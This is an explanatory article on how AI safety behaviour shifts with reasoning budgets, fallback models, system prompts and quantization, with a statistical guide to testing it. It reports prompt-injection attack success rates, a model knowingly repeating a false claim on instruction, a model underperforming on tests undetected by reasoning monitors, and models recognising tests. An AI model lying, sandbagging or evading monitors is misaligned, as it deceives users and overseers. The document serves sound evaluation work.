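Honesty results usually come as one score per model. Anthropic uses MASK, a test that establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it will contradict that belief under pressure. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on this test than other recent Claude models. For example, it sometimes argued that the moon landing was faked when a system prompt told it to. In its reasoning, it recognized that the claim was false, then decided that repeating it would do little harm.

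A larger reasoning budget wouldn't necessarily fix this failure, because the model had already noticed the problem. A smaller budget might make the model lie less or more, depending on whether it first stops judging harm or stops recognizing the falsehood.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra mainly compares model generations. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning text and concluded that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Xin similarly found that a model can leave out written steps only when the problem is easy enough to solve without them.

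### Resistance to hidden instructions

The Fable 5.1 card reports its prompt injection results separately with and without thinking. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer through its screen. Gray Swan also ran a stronger version of the attacker on the coding scenarios. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. Probes are extra detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

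| Test and model | Thinking on | Thinking off | Thinking on, with probes | Thinking off, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 2.68 | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Coding, Sonnet 5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, Opus 5 | 90.93 | 84.94 | 18.21 | 17.00 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, Sonnet 5 | 19.47 | 40.30 | 15.76 | 37.51 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.18 | 3.57 | 0.18 | 3.29 |
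| Computer use, Sonnet 5 | 2.25 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 1.04 |

Without probes, attacks succeeded less often with thinking on in four of the six comparisons. The most convincing comparison is Sonnet 5 under the stronger attacker, where turning thinking off doubled the success rate over thousands of attempts. This agrees with the experiments in which longer reasoning helped o1 and QwQ-32B ignore planted text.

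The difference looks even larger for Opus 5 in computer use, with 100 successes out of 2,800 attempts without thinking and 5 with it. The 100 successes came from four scenarios and the 5 from one. Repeated attempts at the same scenario are not independent, so the real effect could be much smaller or larger than the ratio suggests.

The value of thinking also depended on the model. Against the stronger attacker, probes cut the attack success rate on Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, while thinking did not help. On Sonnet 5, thinking alone cut the rate from 40% to 19%, while probes with thinking off cut it only to 38%. An operator who turns thinking off to save money can't assume that another safeguard will make up for it.

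These figures replace some faulty ones. Gray Swan discovered that in its evaluations for earlier cards, runs of Claude 5 models labeled "without thinking" had used thinking, because Anthropic had changed its API to turn thinking on whenever the customer left the setting blank. Both rows in those cards therefore reported results with thinking. Ordinary customers could miss a changed default too, since a specialist testing company did.

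A cheaper model can be harder to attack than a more expensive one. In a browser test with thinking on and no extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time against Sonnet 5, 2.09% against Opus 5 and 2.64% against Fable 5.1. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports improved resistance in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. These models differ in training as well as cost, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of size.

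### When an older model answers

Fable has filters for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a filter detects a risky request, an older, less capable Opus model may answer instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said its safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average.

A low average can conceal a high risk for some users. Suppose the main model follows 1% of hidden instructions, the older model follows 10%, and the older model answers 5% of requests. The overall rate is

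0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%.

Few users would notice the difference. But a security engineer whose work constantly triggers the filter would face nearly the full 10%.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports which model answered each request. The next table gives the share of requests that fell back to an older model and how often attacks succeeded in each case, without probes. The approximate figures are calculated from the published totals.

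| Test | Answered by an older model | Attack success, older model | Attack success, Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 95% | 9.8% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | about 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Browser use | about 16% | about 12% | about 0.9% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 23% | 0.06% | 0.07% |

In both coding tests, every successful attack recorded against "Fable 5.1" actually succeeded against Opus 4.8, the fallback model that answered in its place. Opus 4.8 also answered 57% of Opus 5's requests in the first coding test, so the comparison of thinking settings partly reflects Opus 4.8's behavior. Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks in that test.

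The coding results don't prove that Opus 4.8 is that much weaker on the same requests. The filter decides which requests Opus 4.8 gets, and probably sends it those with the most security-related content. The attacks may also have been better suited to Opus 4.8, since Gray Swan trained the first coding attacker against earlier Claude models and the browser attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7.

The Gray Swan benchmark supports this explanation. Its attacks came from public competitions and were selected because they worked on many different models, and falling back made no measurable difference on them. Sending identical requests to both models with the filter off would give a clearer answer.

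Falling back to older models can also weaken refusal. Anthropic had AI investigators test the full system on about 720 scenarios, with its filters and fallbacks active, and found small regressions in several areas. The older models answered some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused. They are also less capable, so their help may be less useful to someone who wants to do harm. Anthropic notes that at such low scores the test mostly picks up slight assistance.

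Users may notice the loss of ability first. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that users complained in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. Within a day, an outside benchmarking company found that the weights had not changed and that a filter was instead passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. According to paddo, Anthropic's own table shows that cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

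A company can also reduce a model's performance without telling the user. In the first version of the Fable 5 *System Card*, Anthropic described a safeguard that made Claude less effective at helping build competing language models, and said the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Two days later, Anthropic revised the card to describe a safeguard that falls back to an Opus model.

OpenAI used a router in ChatGPT to choose between a fast GPT-5 model and a reasoning one. Testing each model separately doesn't show which one will receive a harmful request. A router that sends easy-looking questions to the fast model could also send it well-disguised harmful requests.

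### Changed defaults

Opus 5.5 has a lower default effort level than Opus 5. It also tends to finish the same task with fewer tokens, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*. A customer who upgrades without changing any settings therefore gets new weights, a lower effort level and probably shorter output all at once.

Anthropic asks developers to retest their existing effort settings and to reconsider prompts that tell Claude to think carefully, according to *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* (Southern, 2026).

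Some measures of safety declined from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower share of harmless replies to single harmful requests, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. As an agent, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, although it also helped most often with legitimate security work. It did as well as Opus 5 or better in every reported prompt injection test, but the *System Card* warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of effort, because the weights changed too.

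AllThings.How reports that thinking was off by default in the earlier Opus 4.7, and that the model followed instructions more literally than its predecessors, particularly at lower effort. This could affect how it applies safety rules. For example, if a pharmacy's system prompt forbids advice on exceeding the maximum dose of ibuprofen, a very literal model might not apply the rule to paracetamol, even though a model that inferred the rule's purpose would.

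### System prompts, filters and test awareness

Most people use a model through a product that adds its own instructions and filters, and these can change the results more than the choice of model does. Anthropic ran its refusal test once through the API with no system prompt and once with the instructions it uses on its Claude.ai website:

| Model | Harmless replies, API | Harmless replies, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
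|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Fable 5.1 did worst of the three through the API and best on the website. The system prompt cut its rate of harmful replies from 5.3% to 0.5%, but also made it refuse a few more harmless requests. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, the system prompt raised the share of appropriate responses from 60% to 94%.

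Suppose a company cut the reasoning budget and the model's rate of harmful replies without a system prompt rose from 5% to 8%. With a system prompt that prevents nine in ten of those replies, the rate would rise only from 0.5% to 0.8%, which a test of a few hundred requests would easily miss. A business that builds on the API with its own short prompt could still see nearly the full increase. Both sets of results also exclude Anthropic's real-time production filters, which could hide even more of a change.

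Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. Gray Swan ran its benchmark on Claude models without protections designed for prompt injection, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such protections. Anthropic also reports results only for models that the competitions hadn't targeted, because people had written the attacks to fit the targeted models. This makes the comparison fairer, but the published figures don't measure how models perform against attacks written for them.

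Models can also recognize that they are being tested. For the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic had an AI investigator study readings of the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, these readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behavior.

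Forkast reports that the testing organization Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high effort. The two figures come from different methods, so they don't show which model is more aware of being tested. A model that reasons less may also notice fewer tests. If so, a difference in refusal between low and high effort could come partly from recognizing the test rather than from thinking harder about the request.

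### Hosting companies and phones

A developer's model card describes the developer's own version of a model, not the versions other companies host. Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 hosted versions of Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed detectably from those of the weights Meta released. Their statistical test needs only about ten samples per prompt.

Their test detects any difference in the distribution of replies, so it can't show whether a host used quantization, changed the software or altered the prompt. It also doesn't measure refusal, which rose, fell or stayed the same in the audits of 4-bit builds. A customer who finds a difference would therefore need a separate test to find out whether safety changed.

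There is less evidence about models that run directly on devices. Google DeepMind treats its on-device robotics model as a separate product with its own model card, which it updated on the same day as the card for the related Gemini Robotics-ER 2. Its Gemma models, which people can download and run themselves, have cards for each family but none for individual quantized builds.

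## How to test whether a safety behavior survives a smaller budget

Neither the number of bits nor the length of the reasoning reliably predicts whether a model will keep refusing, so anyone who compresses a model or shortens its reasoning has to test the result against the original. The steps are mostly the same in both cases, but tests of shorter reasoning also have to track how many tokens the model actually uses.

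### Describe the version and set the limits first

The tester first records everything that could change the replies. For any model, this includes the chat format, system prompt, sampling temperature, output cap and reasoning settings. For a compressed model, it also includes the original checkpoint, the quantization method, the bits per weight and group size, the precision of the attention state, and the serving software and its version. Some quantization methods use sample text, called calibration text, to choose the rounded values, and the tester records that text too.

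Small details of the setup can change a test's result. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, made GPTQ and AWQ builds from five samples of calibration text. In five of eight comparisons, changing the sample reversed which method scored higher. Xu and colleagues found that the format of the attention state alone could remove refusals. Kaya fixed the date in Llama's chat format so that runs on different days would be comparable.

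The tester then chooses the behaviors, the prompts, the judge and the equivalence margin, which is the largest shift that will count as no practical difference. The tester has to make these choices before seeing the results, because afterward it is tempting to pick a margin that the build meets. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had a margin stated in advance.

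Testers also need to choose the scoring rule in advance. Singh raised one uncompressed model's measured math accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule for extracting answers from its replies. That difference was larger than any compression effect in the paper.

### Compare the replies prompt by prompt

Both versions should answer the same prompts. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows how to analyze the results with McNemar's test (1947), which uses only the prompts whose labels differ between the two versions. If compression has no net effect, each of those labels is equally likely to have changed in either direction.

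Suppose a tester runs 500 harmful prompts and the original complies with 100 of them. After compression, 30 refusals become harmful compliance and 12 cases of harmful compliance become refusals, so the build complies with 118. The shift is (30 - 12)/500, or 3.6 percentage points, and the churn is 42/500, or 8.4%. The exact McNemar test gives

*p* = 2 × P(*X* ≤ 12) ≈ 0.008,

where *X* is the number of heads in 42 tosses of a fair coin. A split this uneven would rarely happen by chance, so compression probably did change the rate.

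A tester who ignored the pairing would miss this, because comparing 100 out of 500 with 118 out of 500 as if the two versions had answered different prompts gives a *p*-value of about 0.17. In a real example from Kübler and colleagues, quantizing the attention computation and its stored state lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.79 points. The paired test gave strong evidence of a loss (*p* = 0.00002), while treating the two scores as independent overestimated the error and obscured the loss.

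They use a one-sided test because they look only for lost accuracy, but a test of refusal should be two-sided, since compression can make a model either more or less cautious.

### Test whether the change is small enough

A high *p*-value is not evidence that two versions behave alike, because with few enough prompts, almost any two models will show no significant difference. Kaya ran into this problem when checking a copy of Qwen2.5 with the real rounding error added to its weights. On the first 150 prompts, the copy shifted by only 0.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the real build. On the full set of 562, the copy shifted by 4.8 points and the real build by 6.2.

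To show that two versions are equivalent, the tester calculates a 90% interval for the shift and checks that all of it lies within the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a rise as large as the margin and one to rule out a fall that large. If *b* prompts change in one direction and *c* in the other, out of *n*, the standard error of the shift is

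SE = √{[(*b* + *c*)/*n* - ((*b* - *c*)/*n*)²]/*n*}.

In the example, the standard error is 1.29 points, so the 90% interval is 3.6 ± 1.645 × 1.29, or about 1.5 to 5.7 points. The interval excludes zero, which agrees with the McNemar test. It also extends beyond 5 points, so the tester can't conclude that the build is equivalent to the original within a 5-point margin.

A shift can also be real but acceptably small. If the same rates held over 1,500 prompts, the interval would be about 2.4 to 4.8 points, and the build would pass the 5-point test despite a clear rise in harmful compliance. Similarly, in *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, well within the paper's 10-point margin.

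### Work out how many prompts the test needs

If the true shift is zero, the number of prompts needed to show equivalence is approximately

*n* = (*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)² × churn / margin².

Here *z*<sub>1</sub> is 1.645, for tests at the 5% level, and *z*<sub>2</sub> is 1.282, for a 90% chance of passing each one-sided test. With 8% churn and a margin of 1 point, the formula gives 2.927² × 0.08/0.01², or roughly 6,900 prompts. The next table also includes 18% churn. Kaya's 4-bit builds had churn of 8% to 18.5% when the tester started the reply.

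| Margin | Prompts needed at 8% churn | Prompts needed at 18% churn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 270 | 620 |
| 3 points | 760 | 1,700 |
| 2 points | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 6,900 | 15,400 |

Because the build has to pass both one-sided tests, its overall chance of passing is about 80%. Raising that to 90% takes about 8,700 prompts in the 1-point example. Singh's published tables use a *z*<sub>2</sub> of 0.84, labeled as 80% power, but 80% is the chance of passing each test. The chance of passing both is about 60%, so testers should treat the sample sizes in those tables as minimums. A true shift increases the number of prompts needed further, because it leaves less room inside the margin.

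Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns about a related mistake in calculating how many prompts a test needs to detect a difference. Many sample-size calculators assume that two separate groups answer the prompts, and applying a common correction for pairing to their result gives half the right number. In one example, three of five formulas and tools gave 515 prompts when the test needed 1,028.

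The formulas also assume that prompts are independent. Fifty harmful requests, each in ten jailbreak wrappers, make 500 prompts, but they carry less information than 500 separate requests. The tester can allow for this by calculating intervals over the 50 requests rather than the 500 prompts. When Kotawala grouped the questions of a knowledge test by subject, the number of neighboring pairs on the leaderboard with too little data to tell them apart rose from four to six out of nine.

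Most prompts never change label, so Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping the ones that are unlikely to change. They cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the questions that did change. For refusal, this would mean choosing prompts that the original model only narrowly refuses. The shift on those prompts will usually be larger than on ordinary traffic, so the tester should use them to detect a change and a representative set to estimate its size.

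Testing many behaviors or builds makes false alarms more likely. Kaya uses Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of *k* *p*-values to be below 0.05/*k*. If the worked example's *p*-value of 0.008 were the smallest of ten, the threshold would be 0.005 and the result would no longer be significant. A release rule that requires every equivalence test to pass doesn't need this correction, because a single failure blocks the release.

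Pooling the models doesn't solve the problem. In Kaya's forced-start test, one of three models clearly shifted, but the pooled result was not significant.

### Add a comparison that should show no effect

Some labels change even when the weights don't. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measures this in two models from Cloudflare that pick one option from a fixed list, such as whether one statement implies another. Both models made the same 2,400 decisions under each condition. The table gives the number that changed:

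| What changed | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit | 20 | 22 |
| Different serving software, 16-bit | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Different batch size, 16-bit | 8 | 15 |
| Different kernel (low-level code), 16-bit | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit quantization | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
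| 4-bit quantization | 139 | 84 to 136 |

The 4-bit builds changed far more decisions than any other source. The effect of the 8-bit format was harder to separate from noise, since it changed 21 decisions in the smaller model and simply restarting that model's 4-bit build changed 20. The kernel could also change without anyone intending it, because the software selected one based on the installed packages and didn't report which one it used.

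A tester should therefore run both versions in the same software, record the kernel, and restart the compressed build more than once. When the larger model's 4-bit build was started three times, the pairs of runs differed on 4, 22 and 22 decisions, so a tester who restarted it only once could have seen just 4 differences and greatly underestimated the noise.

The effects also aren't additive, so a tester can't change the software and subtract its effect later. The smaller model's 8-bit build made 51 decisions differently from the original when both ran in the same software, but 47 when the original ran in different software. The audit *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* has this weakness because its AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in different software from their baselines.

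These models give one choice per question, whereas a chat model writes longer replies that tiny numerical differences can change. Refusal tests therefore need their own noise measurement. Restarting the original model and repeating the test measures the noise from the serving software. Testing an 8-bit build, which Kaya used as a baseline, measures how much the labels change when the weights barely change. If either control shows a clear shift in harmful compliance, the tester should find out why before drawing conclusions about the 4-bit build.

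### Measure both errors and check the judge

A test of harmful compliance can't replace a test of over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (-0.03). One model refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The tester should repeat the whole paired comparison on harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, and report the change in each rate separately.

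Al Hasan and Biswas also found that two automated judges from different model families agreed well on over-refusal but varied substantially on harmful compliance. The labels for harmful prompts therefore need the most human checking.

In Kaya's forced-start test, the judge agreed with the human labels on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model. Chance-corrected agreement fell below Kaya's preset minimum for two of the three models, so Kaya relied mainly on the human labels. The judge labeled 21.1% of Qwen2.5's replies harmful, compared with 38.3% in the human labels.

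Much of the gap came from the 128-token cap on replies. About 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5 build's replies reached the cap, and many opened like refusals, began to comply and were then cut off. The judge's labels differed from the human labels on 27.9% of the replies that reached the cap, compared with 12.9% of those that ended sooner.

A cap can cause the opposite error too. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes replies that open by offering help and decline a few words later, for example by agreeing to help with creative writing but not with fake reviews. A short cap could cut off the refusal and make the reply look like compliance. The simplest remedy is to let replies finish. If that takes too much compute, the tester can rerun a sample with a higher cap, as Kaya did on 150 prompts per model. Tripling the cap left Llama's shift at -10.7 points and raised Qwen2.5's from 4.0 to 6.0.

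Human labels can change the test's conclusion even when the judge makes few mistakes. Suppose a person finds that 6 of the 30 new cases of harmful compliance in the worked example were refusals. The split becomes 24 to 12, the shift falls to 2.4 points, and *p* rises to about 0.07. The tester should therefore apply Kaya's blind human labeling to all 42 changed pairs and a sample of the rest.

### Record how much the model actually reasons

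Models often don't use the amount of reasoning requested. Verma found that Qwen3-8B used 433 reasoning tokens on math problems when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Kraishan found that DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 thinking model averaged more than 1,000 tokens even when the requested limit was zero. The length of GPT-5.1's reasoning barely varied because the service relaying the requests converted each limit into an effort level.

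A graph of refusal against the requested budget can be flat just because the amount of reasoning never changed. The tester should record the number of tokens used on every reply and plot refusal against that number instead. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) also counts the tokens spent on retries and on extra requests for a final answer. A larger limit can use fewer tokens in total if it lets the model finish the first time.

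Testers can enforce a reasoning limit by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) used this method to test limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000, and found no single budget that suited every model. One coding model's solve rate was almost 20 percentage points higher when it was forced to answer at a moderate limit than when it could reason freely.

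Truncation and effort settings need separate curves, compared at points where the model actually used the same average number of reasoning tokens. If low effort produces 400 reasoning tokens on average, it should be compared with the cutoff that also produces an average of 400.

The test should also include a run with no reasoning. In *Broken Chains* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 53% of problems without explicit reasoning, but only 17% when its reasoning was cut off at half the usual token budget. If refusal behaves the same way, an operator might do better to turn reasoning off than to interrupt it.

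Whether reasoning is on can matter more than how long it runs. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested whether four models could tell when a practical constraint applied and when it had been removed. With thinking on, all four became much more likely to apply the constraint after it had been removed, and raising the budget from 256 to 16,384 tokens barely changed this. This may be partly because some budget settings had little effect on the actual reasoning, as with Kraishan's GPT-5.1.

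### Close the reasoning before asking for the answer

When a tester cuts off a model's reasoning, the way they then ask for the answer can change the result as much as the cutoff itself. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six small models a list of possible auction bids with the chance of winning at each. They stopped the reasoning after 768 tokens and measured how much of the gap between each model's bids without reasoning and an exact calculator's bids had closed.

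Phi-4-mini-reasoning closed 42% of the gap when asked for its answer with the reasoning block still open, and 84% when the end-of-reasoning marker was inserted first after the same reasoning. Inserting the marker also raised how often its chosen option matched the one stated in its reasoning, from 57% to 95%. Four other models gained 5 to 14 points from the marker, and Qwen3-4B gained nothing.

The task had nothing to do with safety, but the same problem could affect refusal. If the reasoning block is still open, a model may keep weighing the request instead of replying, and the judge would then label unfinished reasoning as a reply. Testers should close the reasoning with the model's own end marker and check a sample of replies against the last verdict in the reasoning. Khaleti and colleagues also let the models stop on their own within 4,096 tokens. Five of the models closed 91% to 100%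 of the gap, so a test with forced lengths can understate what a model does in normal use.

The reply also needs its own token allowance. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compared a 512-token cap shared by reasoning and reply with separate caps of 512 tokens for reasoning and 1,500 for the reply. For Qwen3-14B, the separate caps reduced the share of cut-off replies by 53 to 97 percentage points, depending on the task. The larger total may explain much of that improvement, but results under the shared cap still mostly reflected unfinished replies.

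Running the same prompts at two budgets is a fair way to measure the effect of truncation. Comparing finished with unfinished reasoning at one budget is misleading because harder problems take longer. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a model with a 512-token limit got 99.0% of math problems right when its reasoning finished in time and 31.8% when it didn't, but it would have missed some of the unfinished problems even without the limit.

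### Plot explicit and inferred harm separately

With these controls in place, the tester can draw a performance profile that plots harmful compliance against reasoning tokens. It should have separate curves for harm that the user states and harm that the model has to infer, because the theory predicts different shapes and a combined average would hide weakness on inferred harm. The gap that Fu and colleagues found between the two was even wider in long inputs. At 64,000 tokens, the average rate of safe replies was 95% for explicit aims and 40% to 45% for inferred ones.

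Each curve needs a matching curve for refusals of harmless prompts, to show whether more reasoning makes the model better at recognizing harm or only more cautious.

The range of budgets to test should depend on how long the model normally reasons. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models at limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Without a tight limit, their average use ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,099 for Qwen 3.6 Plus, so an 8,000-token limit might rarely affect one model but regularly interrupt another. Models with shorter reasoning also generally lost accuracy more gradually as the limit tightened.

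Reasoning models usually sample tokens at random, so the tester should collect several replies per prompt. These repeats don't count as extra prompts. Kraishan collected ten replies for each version of 30 scenarios but treated only the scenarios as independent when testing for an effect.

### Decide whether to release

Some behaviors can be slightly less reliable than in the original, while others need a fixed floor, a minimum rate of safe responses that applies however the original performs. The limits in this table are examples, and the right ones depend on how much harm a failure could cause.

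| Behavior | Rule | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal and exact formatting | Allow a small loss | The 90% interval for the shift stays within 3 points |
| Refusal of disguised requests for moderate harm | Allow a small loss and set a maximum rate | The interval stays within 2 points and harmful compliance stays below 10% |
| Refusal of requests for severe harm | Set a fixed floor | At least 99% safe responses, with 95% confidence |
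| Irreversible actions by an agent | Set a fixed floor and a safe default | At least 99.9% safe actions, and a question to the user if reasoning runs out |

A relative limit is too weak for severe harms because small losses accumulate. A developer could approve five versions in a row, each one point worse than the last, and end up five points below where it started. A faithful copy of an unsafe model would also pass.

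A fixed floor takes many prompts to establish, even if the model never fails. If a build has no failures in 300 trials, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the *p* that solves

(1 - *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05,

which is almost exactly 1%. A perfect score on 300 prompts is therefore just enough for the 99% floor. A floor of 99.9% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure. These figures describe prompts like the ones in the test. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time.

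Each test can end in a pass, a failure or no clear answer. The worked example has no clear answer at a 5-point margin, because the true shift could be on either side of it. For a safety behavior, an unclear result should block the release until the developer has better evidence. When a test falls short, Singh suggests running more prompts, widening the margin and reporting the new one, or publishing the interval without calling the versions equivalent. Widening the margin after seeing the result would defeat the margin's purpose here. The developer could instead run a new, larger test with its size fixed in advance, or switch to an 8-bit build and test that. Adding prompts a few at a time until the build passes would make a lucky pass more likely.

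For reasoning models, the profile shows whether a larger budget would help. If compliance with requests whose harmful aim must be inferred is still falling at the planned budget, and over-refusal isn't rising to match, the developer should raise the budget. If compliance is flat, more reasoning won't help, and the developer needs a different build, a better system prompt or a separate filter.

A developer can also use more compute only on the uncertain cases. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* reports that passing the least confident 17% to 18% of decisions to a more precise model gave 99.5% to 99.7% agreement with the original on public tasks. On the private data, that level of agreement required passing on 26% to 30% of decisions. This method is less likely to help with well-disguised harmful requests, because a model can be confident that such a request is harmless.

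When a model reaches its reasoning limit before deciding whether to help, the system shouldn't force a decision. An agent about to delete files or send money should stop and ask the user. A chatbot can usually try again with a larger budget first. If 3% of requests reach the limit, rerunning them with up to 4,000 tokens each adds at most 120 tokens per request, averaged over all requests. Declining them all would use fewer tokens, but most would probably be harmless, and over-refusal would rise by almost 3 percentage points.
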